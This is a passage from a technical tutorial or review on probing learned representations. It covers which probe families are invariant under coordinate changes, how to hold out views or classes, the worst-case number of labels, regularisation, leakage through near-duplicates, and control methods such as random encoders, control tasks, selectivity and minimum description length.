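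Many families meet it, including the family of all continuous functions, so Lee and Kondor add a second requirement to keep the probe simple. The scores must form a vector space of finite dimension, meaning that they are all the weighted sums of some fixed, finite list of functions. They prove that only one sequence of families satisfies both requirements: the polynomials of degree at most 0, at most 1, at most 2, and so on. (The family containing only the zero score also qualifies.) The proof has four steps:

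1. The family contains every shifted copy of a score, and so also the difference between a score and a slightly shifted copy, divided by the size of the shift. Because its dimension is finite, it contains the limit of these quotients, which is the derivative.
2. A finite-dimensional family that contains all its derivatives can include only polynomials, exponentials, and products and sums of the two (waves count as exponentials with imaginary exponents).
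3. Stretching the coordinates turns an exponential with rate μ into one with rate tμ, for any nonzero t. These are infinitely many independent functions, too many for a finite-dimensional family, so only polynomials remain.
4. From one polynomial of the highest degree, changes of coordinates generate all the others of that degree. For example, x² becomes (x + y)², which brings in the product xy. Derivatives then supply the lower degrees.

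The theorem rules out some natural shortcuts. A full quadratic probe on a wide representation has too many coefficients to be practical, so a tester might keep only the 50 most useful squares and products. Lee and Kondor tried this in 64 dimensions with a target that was quadratic plus a little noise. They changed the coordinates at random 20 times, each time rewriting the full quadratic probe in the new coordinates without retraining it. Its scores matched the originals to within about 10⁻¹¹. The 50-term probe could not be rewritten to match the new coordinates, and its predictions became far worse than always guessing the average.

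They prefer a probe that multiplies two linear scores and adds a third:

(u·z + a)(v·z + b) + w·z + c.

This "rank-1" probe is quadratic but has only about 3d coefficients, and it keeps its form in any coordinates. However, rank-1 probes do not form a vector space, because the sum of two of them may need two products. The family that Lee and Kondor prefer therefore does not meet their second requirement.

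The same observation weakens the case against MLPs. The family of MLPs with a fixed number of hidden units is also unaffected by any affine change, because the first layer can absorb G and c. The vector-space requirement excludes this family, but that requirement is just one way of formalising "simple". In practice, MLPs were much less stable. Lee and Kondor changed the coordinates of representations from Pythia-70m, a small language model, 20 times and retrained several probes after each change. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score of an MLP had a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.001 for the linear and rank-1 probes. Since the change doesn't affect the family, this variation must come from training.

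The symmetry argument also applies only to the final layer, where a matrix turns the representation directly into outputs. In earlier layers, networks with the same behaviour may differ in other ways, as Lee and Kondor acknowledge.

### What quadratic probes add in experiments

Lee and Kondor first tested labels for which they knew the probe degree required. They hid two ±1 values, a and b, in a 64-dimensional representation and asked whether the two were equal. Linear probes scored 50% and quadratic probes scored 100%. They also placed 2N points on a circle with alternating labels, for N from 2 to 8. Probes of degree N − 1 scored at chance, and probes of degree N reached at least 98.5% on new points. The N = 5 case is the odd-even split of the ten objects.

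The chance-level scores depend on training as well as on the family. A polynomial of degree 4 can classify nine of the ten objects correctly, since that takes only eight sign changes. But the alternating labels cancel out for every polynomial below degree 5, just as they do for linear scores, so a probe that ignores its input has the lowest loss. A tester who trains by minimising the loss will not find the probe with 90% accuracy.

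Their grammatical example was whether a subject and a verb agree in number. The two agree when both are singular or both are plural, so the label depends on the product of two features, much as in the test with a and b. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties, applied each to the subject and to the verb, and gave the resulting 60 scores to a second probe. The figures are the probability that this second probe ranks a random agreeing pair above a random disagreeing one.

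| Language model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-1 quadratic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The full quadratic probe can represent every rank-1 probe, so in principle it can do at least as well. It did worse because it overfitted, scoring at least 0.995 on its 4,000 training pairs. A more powerful probe helped only when it had few enough coefficients for the amount of data.

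These results are weaker evidence about the language models than they look. To prevent the probe from recognising individual sentences, Lee and Kondor took each subject and its verb from different sentences. The model never processed the two together, so it cannot have computed whether they agree. It represented the grammatical number of each word, and the quadratic probe compared them, which takes only one multiplication. Advocates of simple probes warn about exactly this problem, that the probe may do the computation being tested for.

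When a property is already linearly readable, a more powerful probe does not improve accuracy. On Pythia-70m, a linear probe with 513 coefficients classified words as singular or plural with 91.9% accuracy (averaged over the two labels), and a full quadratic probe with 131,841 coefficients reached 91.7%. The linear probe took 38 seconds to train, and the quadratic probe took 44 minutes. In 768 dimensions, the quadratic probe was too computationally demanding to train.

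A linear probe may also fail more because of the label than because of the encoder, as with the black and white pieces in the Othello experiment that Lee and colleagues describe. A piece's colour is the product of its ownership (whether it belongs to the player to move) and whose turn it is, so a quadratic probe could recover the colour if the turn is also linearly readable. But a tester would learn more by finding that ownership is the better label.

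### A multilayer probe on photographs

Dubois and colleagues used their distillation method to compare linear and MLP probes on TinyImageNet's 200 categories. The MLP had two hidden layers of 2,048 units each. They also trained an encoder specifically for MLP probes by placing a network of the same shape between the representation and the training objective.

| Encoder trained for | Probe | Accuracy, all labels | Accuracy, 10 labels per category |
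| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probes | Linear | 45.9% | 25.3% |
| Linear probes | MLP | 46.4% | 25.6% |
| MLP probes | MLP | 47.5% | 26.1% |

On the same encoder, the MLP scored only half a percentage point higher than the linear probe. With a 512-dimensional representation, the MLP has about 5.7 million weights and the linear probe has about 100,000. If the encoder had kept much information about the categories that only a nonlinear probe could use, and there were enough labels to learn from, the gain should have been larger. But the 200 categories are a single task that people find meaningful, so the small gain is little evidence about odd groupings. The circle example shows that linear and nonlinear probes can differ completely on those.

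Training the encoder for the MLP added another 1.1 points, about twice the gain from switching the probe. This supports the view that how good an encoder is depends on the probe family. Extra width also helped MLP probes less than linear ones, as the MLP probes' lower dimension requirements suggest.

### Matching the probe to the question

The best rule is to probe with the kind of classifier that users will train on the representation. People who download a frozen encoder often train a linear classifier on it, so a tester who wants to know which invariant tasks they will be able to solve should use linear probes with a bias. If users will train an MLP with two hidden layers, the tester should use that. An encoder that passes only with the MLP is then satisfactory, even if the MLP does part of the computation the task requires.

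To find out whether the encoder has kept the classes distinct at all, testers should use the most powerful probe their data can support and treat the resulting information estimate as a lower bound. A simple probe is unsuitable here because it can fail even when the classes are still distinct.

Other testers want to know how the encoder arranges the classes. They can start with a linear probe, raise the polynomial degree one step at a time, and report the lowest degree that works. If a full polynomial has too many coefficients, they can use rank-1 products instead. If the linear probe fails on the rotated photographs and the quadratic probe succeeds, the tester should also try both on upright photographs alone. If the linear probe succeeds there, the quadratic probe was probably needed to remove the effect of orientation, and the tester should not describe the encoder as invariant.

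Testers should choose the probe family before they see any scores, because almost any encoder will pass if they keep making the probe more powerful. They should also name the family when they state the result. For example, "linear probes with a bias solve 45 of the 511 groupings" is a complete claim about the circle encoder. "The encoder supports 45 groupings" omits the family and is false for probes of degree 5, which solve all 511.

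## How many labelled examples to use and how to split them

A linear probe with a bias can fit any labels on d + 1 affinely independent examples, because Burges's theorem applies to single photographs as well as to class averages. Suppose an encoder outputs d = 4,096 numbers per photograph, and a tester trains a probe on 4,000 photographs. If their representations are affinely independent, as they normally are, the probe can reach 100% training accuracy even on random labels. By Cover's count, it can also fit half of all labellings of 8,194 photographs.

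Perfect training accuracy therefore means nothing here, and what a score on held-out photographs shows depends on which ones the tester holds out.

### Holding out views

To test invariance, the tester trains the probe on some views of every object and tests it on the others. For example, the training set could contain the ten upright photographs and the test set the 30 turned ones. If the encoder is invariant, a probe that is right about all the upright photographs is also right about all the turned ones, so a drop in accuracy on the turned photographs shows that the encoder is not invariant. Equal accuracy doesn't show that the encoder is invariant, because the probe can achieve it by using only the coordinates that don't change with orientation.

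Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, ran a demanding version of this test. They drew scenes of people and animals in two visual styles and trained linear probes to predict each figure's position from the representations of DINOv3, an image encoder. The correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 within one style but fell to 0.65 when they trained on one style and tested on the other, a drop that a test set in the training style would not have revealed.

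### Holding out classes

A tester who instead wants to know whether a label such as "has a handle" follows the geometry of the representation needs to hold out whole objects. The tester trains the probe without any photographs of the teapot, then checks whether it classifies the teapot as having a handle, like the mug and the hammer. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* gives a simple case, in which a probe trained to tell red triangles from red circles is tested on blue ones.

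The two kinds of split can give very different results. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded neurons in monkeys that had to keep track of which of two sets of rules applied. Each set of rules covered four of the eight types of trial. In one prefrontal area, shortly after an image appeared, a linear probe identified the current rules with about 90% accuracy on new trials of types included in training, but did no better than chance on types left out of training.

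They also trained a small neural network to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even, and as above 4 or not. There are 35 ways to split eight digits into two groups of four. Linear probes on the network's last hidden layer solved all 35, with an average accuracy of 96% on new images of digits seen in the probe's training. Only probes for the two groupings the network was trained on also worked on digits left out of the probe's training.

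It is less clear that the stricter test is more informative about behaviour. When the monkeys made mistakes, accuracy on held-out trial types and ordinary accuracy both fell by five to seven points in the two prefrontal areas. Only the fall on held-out trial types was statistically significant, because the ordinary figures had wider margins of error.

A tester can also hold out combinations of things that each appear in the training examples. Suppose an encoder represents a photograph of two objects by adding their vectors, which are (1, 0) for the mug, (0, 1) for the key and (−1, −1) for the shoe. The tester trains a probe to detect the mug on two photographs, one of the mug with the key, at (1, 1), and one of the key with the shoe, at (−1, 0). The probe with the widest margin computes the score 2x + y − 0.5, which is positive for the photograph with the mug and negative for the one without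 it. A photograph of the mug with the shoe is at (0, −1) and scores −1.5, so the probe misses the mug.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) study this failure in representations that contain more concepts than dimensions. Ignoring constant factors, they estimate that recovering 100 active concepts out of a million requires about 920 dimensions with nonlinear methods and 20,000 with linear ones.

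### Why supporting every grouping does not help with unseen classes

An encoder that meets the dimension condition can still fail completely on held-out classes. For example, a probe might be trained on nine of ten objects, with the teapot held out. Linear probes can realise every labelling of the ten, so two probes can fit all nine training labels but put the teapot in different groups. Since both fit the training data, the teapot's predicted label depends on the training method.

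For example, if an encoder outputs a 1 in the object's own position and 0 elsewhere, and the teapot is missing from training, the teapot's coordinate is 0 in every training example. A penalty on large weights then keeps the teapot's weight at zero, so its score is just the bias. If the ten objects are split into two groups of five, leaving out the teapot leaves four objects in its group and five in the other. The bias then favours the larger group, and the probe gets the teapot wrong. The same happens whichever object the tester leaves out, so the probe scores 0 out of 10. Holding out one object from each group keeps the groups equal, but the bias is then zero and the probe has no basis for a prediction.

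The regular simplex, which is the best arrangement for solving every grouping, gives the same result. A label carries over to new classes only if the encoder represents it similarly across classes, for example by adding roughly the same vector to every object with a handle. Bernardi and colleagues show that an encoder can do this and still support every grouping. They start with four conditions at the corners of a square. The two labels that match the square's sides carry over perfectly, but no line separates one diagonal pair of corners from the other. Moving the corners out of the plane makes the diagonal pairs separable, and the two side labels still carry over well over a wide range of distortions.

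### Why one representation per class saves labels

With an invariant encoder, one labelled photograph per object is enough for any invariant task. Dubois and colleagues prove that no other encoder can guarantee this. For example, if linear probes can solve every grouping but the mug's views have different representations, a probe trained on one photograph per object to tell the mug from everything else may misclassify another view of the mug.

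1. Take the convex hull of all 40 representations. At least one of its corners is a view of the mug. Otherwise the mug's views would all lie inside the hull of the other objects, and no linear probe could pick out the mug.
2. A flat boundary can cut off any corner of a convex hull from all the other points, including the mug's other representations.
3. Train on the mug view at that corner and all 36 photographs of the other objects. The boundary from step 2 fits this training set perfectly, but it misclassifies the mug's other representations.

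The argument concerns the worst probe that fits the data. Real training methods tend to produce a wide margin, which puts the boundary about halfway between the mug view and the other objects. If the mug's views lie close together, such a probe will probably classify them all correctly. An encoder that is only approximately invariant can therefore still greatly reduce the number of labels needed.

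### How many random examples it takes

When the tester labels photographs at random, some objects may not come up. Suppose a fraction pᵢ of all photographs show object i. The chance that n random examples all miss it is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. With an invariant encoder that supports every grouping, a probe that fits the examples is right about every object it has seen and, in the worst case, wrong about every other one. The expected error is then

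Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

If all K classes are equally common, this equals

(1 − 1/K)ⁿ.

If 20 labelled examples are drawn uniformly at random from ten objects, the chance that a given object is missing from them is 12%. A probe that guesses between two labels for unseen objects would therefore make errors on about 6% of test cases because of missing objects. Reducing the chance that a given object is missing to below 1% takes 44 examples. On average, the tester needs 10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or about 29, examples before all ten objects have appeared.

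Dubois and colleagues wrongly present this formula as the worst case over all invariant tasks, including those with unequal class frequencies. With two classes and ten examples, equal frequencies give an expected error of 0.001, but frequencies of 1/11 and 10/11 give 0.035, because the examples miss the rare class 39% of the time and that class makes up 9% of the test photographs. The proof applies Jensen's inequality to a function of 1/p, where p is a class's frequency. With n examples, that function is concave only where p is below 2/(n + 1), so the proof fails when classes are more common than that.

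*The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) gives the correct worst case for the total frequency of the classes that a random sample of n examples misses. A class adds most to this total when its frequency is 1/(n + 1), because a much rarer class adds little even when it is missed, and the sample rarely misses a much more common one. For large samples, the worst case for K classes therefore has K − 1 rare classes with frequencies close to 1/(n + 1) and one common class with the rest. Equal frequencies are the worst case only up to about n = K + √(2K), which is 14 examples for ten classes. With 20 examples, nine classes at 1/21 and one at 12/21 give an error of 16%, compared with 12% for equal frequencies.

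The difference grows quickly with more data. With K − 1 classes at 1/(n + 1), the error is approximately

(K − 1) / (en),

where e is 2.718, and for n > K no set of frequencies can push it above K/(en). The worst case therefore falls in proportion to 1/n, while the error for equal frequencies falls exponentially. With 100 examples of ten classes, the worst case is about 3.3%, and equal frequencies give 0.003%. To guarantee an error below 1% whatever the frequencies, 368 random examples are enough and 44 are not. A tester who can choose which photographs to label should avoid the problem by labelling at least one of each object.

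If the number of classes is unknown, the tester can use the sample to estimate the share of all examples that belong to unseen classes. The Good–Turing estimate, which Berend and Kontorovich describe, is the fraction of sampled examples whose class appears exactly once. If six of 200 sampled photographs each show an object that appears in no other photograph in the sample, unseen objects probably account for about 3% of all the photographs the sample was drawn from.

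The practical advice that Dubois and colleagues draw from their formula still holds after the correction, because having fewer classes also lowers the worst case. They trained four encoders with augmentations at 25%, 50%, 100% and 200% of the usual strength, and those trained with stronger augmentations needed fewer labels to reach the same accuracy. This only roughly supports the theory, because stronger augmentations also raised accuracy when all the labels were available.

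### Sizing a comparison between two encoders

Real encoders are not exactly invariant, so a tester can't calculate how many labels are needed from K alone. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) suggests starting with a pilot study. The tester compares the two encoders on a small dataset, then uses the difference in accuracy to decide how much more data to collect. The aim is at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with McNemar's test, which counts only the test examples that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong.

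The sizes they recommended reached this level in their experiments, but they come from a faulty formula. A probe with d + 1 weights of 32 bits each has (2³²)ᵈ⁺¹ possible settings, but they count only 2³² × (d + 1). With the right count, the formula would require about 73 million examples to estimate accuracy to within five points in 4,096 dimensions. A better method is to resample the pilot data and see how often a test of a given size detects the difference.

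The effective size of the test set also depends on the split. If the tester holds out ten objects with 100 photographs each, the probe's predictions for photographs of the same object tend to be right or wrong together, so the test set is closer to ten independent cases than to 1,000.

### Regularisation

With few labels, many linear probes fit the training data, and regularisation influences which one the tester gets. The usual method adds a penalty λ‖W‖² to the training loss, where λ is a constant and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This discourages the probe from relying on directions in which the representations barely vary, because using them requires large weights.

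In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained linear probes on a 1,280-dimensional image encoder, using 4,000 photographs in ten categories and replacing 40% of the training labels with wrong ones. With their software's default penalty, accuracy on correctly labelled test photographs was 50.2%. Choosing the penalty on 1,000 further photographs raised it to 85.9%. Nearly all the differences between the categories' averages lay in 40 directions, so the other 1,240 mainly helped the probe memorise wrong labels. Keeping only the directions with the most variance gave 84.1%, slightly below the result with the tuned penalty.

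Those 1,000 photographs had correct labels, but a tester with noisy data may not have correct labels to validate on. If 40% of the validation labels were wrong in the same random way, a probe with true accuracy a would score 0.044 + 0.556a on average. The best probe would still tend to score highest, but the tester would need more validation examples to identify it.

A fixed penalty can also make a comparison between encoders unfair, because it has more effect on encoders whose outputs vary less. When Kutluozen and colleagues used the same penalty throughout, linear probes explained 88% of the variance in the figures' positions with the trained encoder and 33% with an untrained copy. Tuning the penalty for the untrained copy raised its score to 66%, so much of the apparent benefit of training had come from the penalty.

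*Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer* (2024) describes a typical way to tune the penalty. The tester sets aside a random 20% of the training data, tries 96 penalties between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁶, retrains on all the training data with the best one, and only then uses the test set. If the test set contains unseen classes, the validation set should too, since a penalty that works well for new views of familiar objects may be wrong for new objects. Chun and colleagues warn that scores also depend on the optimiser, when training stops and how the tester handles unequal class sizes, so a report should give these settings.

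A penalised probe can fail on a grouping that some linear probe would solve. To find out whether such a probe exists, the tester should use the linear program without a penalty.

### Near-duplicates in the training and test sets

A random split can put nearly identical photographs in the training and test sets. If a tester films each object and splits the frames at random, most test frames will have been taken a fraction of a second after a training frame. A probe that has memorised the training frames will then score well, even if it fails on a new video of the same objects. Random crops of one photograph cause the same problem if the tester makes them before splitting the data.

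The remedy is to split by source. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) uses linear probes to predict the positions of a robot's wrist and the object it is handling, and keeps all frames from one episode on the same side of the split. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) leaves entire types of scenario out of training, so that a probe on a language model can't succeed by recognising a familiar setting.

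How much the training and test sets should differ depends on the claim. If the claim is that linear probes can group these ten objects in any orientation, photographs of the same mug can appear in both sets, as long as the test views really differ from the training views. If the claim is that the encoder represents whether an object has a handle, using the same mug in both sets is a leak, because the probe can identify the mug and output the label it learned for it.

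## Controls that separate the representation from the probe

Even on a clean test set, a high probe score may depend little on the encoder. The answer may be easy to read from the raw input, or the probe may be powerful enough to learn almost any labels. To check for this, testers run controls: they repeat the test with a different representation or different labels and compare the scores.

### Raw input features

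The simplest control is to train the same probe on the input itself. In the running example, a linear probe on the pixels can pass the whole test. Suppose the ten objects' photographs are black and white and measure 32 × 32 pixels. A quarter-turn only rearranges the pixel values, so the list of 1,024 values is an equivariant representation. The turns carry each pixel through four positions, and the sum of the values at those positions never changes. There are 1,024 / 4 = 256 such sums, which give the probe 256 usable dimensions, and ten classes need only nine. Unless the ten class averages are affinely dependent, the probe can solve all 511 groupings in all four orientations.

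An encoder that passes this test may therefore have added nothing. A harder test uses more classes than the pixels can support (more than 257 here), or classes that differ by more than a rearrangement of pixels, such as different mugs in different kitchens.

For text, the usual control is a classifier trained on word counts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a classifier given only the text and a constant guess of the most common label. The comparison with text can matter a lot. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe on layer 11 of a language model identified which of ten emotions a description expressed with 63.6% accuracy. Chance is 10%, but a classifier using only word counts reached 54.6%, so the layer added only nine points.

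Word counts do badly when meaning depends on how words combine. On sentiment, Lee and Kondor report a score of 0.97 for their probes and 0.83 for word counts, where 0.5 is chance. The gap arises partly because "not bad" is positive even though "bad" is negative. A tester can also choose inputs whose wording is misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 such queries to test whether probes could identify the capabilities a query requires. The probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for three text-only classifiers.

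Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, built a much stronger baseline for a different question: whether a language model saw certain texts during training. Researchers have tried to answer this by training a linear probe to separate texts the model saw from texts it did not. Braun trained the same kind of probe on four sets of surface features:

- the average of the text's word vectors, before any layer has processed them;
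- counts of strings of three to five characters;
- six simple statistics, such as length and the share of digits;
- measures of how probable a different language model finds the text.

On WikiMIA, a test set in which the seen texts are older than the unseen ones, this baseline reached 86% accuracy. A probe that separates the two groups there may have detected only a difference in topic. On two parts of the Pile, a public training corpus, the baseline scored 49–52%, about chance, so surface features could not explain a probe's success there.

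Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can falsely suggest memorisation when the baseline has many features. Braun simulated data with no memorisation and tested whether the best layer beat the baseline. The false alarm rate was 3% with 96 baseline features and 99% with 1,200. The larger baseline had more directions to estimate from the same data, so it did worse on new examples (57% accuracy instead of 65%), and the layers appeared to beat it.

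Braun compares a model's layers with one another to cancel the baseline. But surface differences are easier to read in some layers than in others, so the method also has to estimate and subtract that pattern. On models with planted texts, one result looked significant at p = 0.0075, but p rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for random variation in the estimated pattern.

### A randomly initialised encoder

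An encoder with random weights has the same architecture as the trained one but has learned nothing, yet it can make just as many groupings separable. Farrell and colleagues found that the share of separable groupings followed the same formula in a random convolutional layer as in a trained image classifier. A high share therefore does not show that training improved the encoder. To test for that improvement, the tester needs labels that people find meaningful.

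Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, trained probes to predict words' parts of speech from the representations of the 2019 language model GPT-2. A linear probe scored 89.6% on the trained model and 38.8% on a copy with random weights. Always guessing the most common tag gives 12.6%. The random copy beats this baseline because its layers still pass on information about the input word, and many words nearly always have the same part of speech.

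The gap between trained and untrained networks was far smaller in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that computes two layers of contextual representations from a fixed vector for each word. A linear probe predicted part of speech with 96.6% accuracy from ELMo's second layer and 96.3% from an untrained network. The gap was probably smaller mainly because this untrained network received ELMo's trained word vectors, whereas Li and colleagues randomised every weight. Testers should therefore specify which weights they randomised.

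*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes using randomised networks as the null hypothesis in a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Similarly, a probe on a fully randomised BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. The paper also suggests randomising a single block of layers or using a checkpoint from partway through training, since each control tests something different.

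A single random network may not be an adequate control. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for concepts in individual coordinates of three language models. Average scores were 0.76–0.84 for the trained models and 0.60–0.68 for random copies. But in one random copy, 11 of 175 concepts passed the study's 0.75 threshold. The study used one random seed, so it doesn't show how much this count varies across seeds.

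### Random labels for each word type

Hewitt and Liang also proposed a control that leaves the encoder alone and changes the labels. Their main task was to tag each word in newspaper text with one of 45 parts of speech. In what follows, a word type is an entry in the vocabulary, and a token is one occurrence of it in a sentence. They built the control task in three steps:

1. For each word type, draw one of the 45 tags at random, in proportion to how often the real tags occur.
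2. Give that tag to every token of the type, whatever its context.
3. Train a new probe of the same design on these labels and test it on new sentences.

For example, every occurrence of the word "run" might be labeled an adverb. To predict this label, a probe has to identify the word and recall its random tag. If a word type was missing from training, the probe can only guess. If 95% of test tokens belong to word types seen in training and guesses are right 10% of the time, the highest possible accuracy is 95.5%.

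Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows results on ELMo's first layer for probes with default settings and for probes limited to a rank-10 weight matrix or 10 hidden units.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
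| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The default MLP is 0.1 points more accurate than the default linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points more accurate on the random labels. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the MLP's high accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about the encoder, and they recommend choosing probes with high selectivity. Shrinking the MLP raised its selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most common way to restrain such probes, did not help.

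They also used selectivity to compare layers. The linear probe was less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that probes use it there as a shortcut to predict the part of speech.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the standard interpretation of selectivity. High selectivity means that the representation encodes the property, and low selectivity means that the probe may have used something else.

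### Why a rich representation can have zero selectivity

The dimension condition contradicts Hewitt and Liang's claim that only the probe itself can learn a control task. The argument for this takes a few steps and does not appear in their paper.

If we treat tokens of the same word type as equivalent, the word types are the equivalence classes and the tokens are the views. The control task gives every token of a type the same label, so it is an invariant task. It is chosen at random from all the invariant tasks on those classes.

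Suppose the encoder is invariant and represents the K word types by K affinely independent points. For any random labelling of these points, some linear probe tags every token correctly. Accuracy on the control is then 100% for all types seen in training. Accuracy on the real task can't be higher, so selectivity on those types is zero or negative.

Low selectivity can therefore result from a rich representation as well as from a probe that is too powerful. If a tester wants an encoder that supports every invariant task, high control accuracy is part of the goal, because the control is one of those tasks.

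Selectivity can also rank encoders in the wrong order. Take the ten objects, and let the control give each object one of two labels by coin flip. If the encoder outputs a 1 in the object's own position and 0 elsewhere, a linear probe always scores 100% on the control. If it places the objects evenly around a circle, the best linear probe makes this many mistakes:

| Objects misclassified | Labellings (of 1,024) |
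| --- | --- |
| 0 | 92 |
| 1 | 370 |
| 2 | 450 |
| 3 | 110 |
| 4 | 2 |

The average accuracy is 84.3%. Suppose the real task is to separate five neighbouring objects on the circle from the other five. A linear probe can do this perfectly with either encoder, so selectivity is about 16 points for the circle and zero for the other encoder, even though the probe fails on most groupings with the circle and on none with the other encoder.

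ELMo's 1,024 dimensions are far too few to meet the condition for the tens of thousands of word types in newspaper text. But a small number of common words make up most of the tokens, so a linear probe can reach fairly high accuracy by labelling those words correctly. Part of the probe's 71.2% accuracy on the control task may therefore be due to the representation.

Li and colleagues found direct evidence that control accuracy depends on the encoder as well as the probe. They gave each word type a random tag and fitted the same probes on trained and random GPT-2. The linear probe's accuracy on these tags fell from 48.8% to 35.8%, and an MLP's fell from 69.6% to 45.7%.

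They also replaced the probe with a prompt, a set of extra input vectors trained to make GPT-2 itself output the tag. On random GPT-2, the prompt scored 13.1% on the real task, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, so it seems to learn very little by itself. The random-encoder control therefore favours the prompt, but the prompt had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points against 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for the linear probe. Its selectivity was low because it did so well on the random tags with the trained model.

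To find out whether the probe or the representation causes low selectivity, the tester can keep the probe and the random labels but replace the representation with a deliberately poor one. For each of the K classes, the tester draws one random point in a space with far fewer than K − 1 dimensions and uses it to represent every view of that class. The classes stay distinct, so a sufficiently powerful probe can still label them all, but a linear probe will fail on most labellings. If control accuracy stays close to 100%, the probe can label almost any set of distinct points and is too powerful for the test. If it falls sharply, the probe was relying on the encoder's arrangement of the classes. With a linear probe, the tester can also compute the rank of the class averages, since a rank of K − 1 with an invariant encoder guarantees 100% control accuracy.

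### Other ways to randomise

Shuffling the labels of individual examples leaves no rule that an encoder could represent. In *From Encoding to Generation*, probes trained on shuffled emotion labels scored 10.6%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Even a powerful probe would score near chance on new examples, so this control detects leaks between the training and test data but doesn't measure the probe's power.

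Shuffling labels within groups can rule out a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on hidden states from a language model's written reasoning to predict whether patching a state (copying it into another run of the model) would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The study therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but destroys any other pattern. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

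*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* degrades the representation instead of the labels, using what it calls a control function. For example, a control function can replace each token's contextual representation with a fixed vector for its word type. The resulting loss of information about the label shows how much the context contributed.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that control tasks and control functions are equivalent. They measure selectivity by loss instead of accuracy. A probe's average loss is H(Y) − I(Y; Z) + D, where D is the error from imperfect fitting. Writing C for the control label, the difference between the two losses is

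[H(C) − I(C; Z) + D_C] − [H(Y) − I(Y; Z) + D_Y].

If the control labels are independent of the representation, I(C; Z) is zero. Apart from constants and fitting errors, the difference then measures I(Y; Z), the information the representation contains about the real label.

However, the word type determines the control label. If the representation identifies the word type, I(C; Z) equals H(C), so the first bracket reduces to D_C and the difference is D_C minus the loss on the real task. When the probe does well on the real task, selectivity mostly measures how badly the probe fits the random labels. This is another form of the conflict described in the previous section.

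Zhu and Rudzicz also report that the two criteria "highly agree" across more than 10,000 probe settings. The rank correlations between the criteria were only 0.09 to 0.16, similar to those between accuracy and loss within each criterion. Since all of these correlations are close to zero, they are weak support for the claim that the criteria agree.

### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy after learning at very different speeds. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by counting how many bits it takes to communicate the labels to someone who already has the representations. Their online code works as follows:

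1. A sender and a receiver agree on a probe design, a training procedure and a division of the data into blocks.
2. The sender transmits the first block of labels without a probe. With two possible labels, each costs 1 bit.
3. Both sides train the same probe on all the labels sent so far.
4. The sender uses this probe to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability q costs −log₂ q bits.
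5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until the receiver has every label.

The total number of bits is the description length. The tester calculates it by training probes on larger and larger parts of the data and adding up the bits, without actually sending anything.

Suppose the 40 photographs have a real label, such as whether the object has a handle, and a control label chosen at random for each object. For simplicity, assume that a probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

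| Photographs | Probability, real label | Bits | Probability, control label | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 6–10 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 11–20 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 7.4 |
| 21–40 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| Total | | 12.3 | | 18.9 |

The probes do equally well on the last 20 photographs, but the total for the control labels is about 50% higher because the probe needed more examples to learn them.

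Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Description length, real / control (kilobits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word vectors | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

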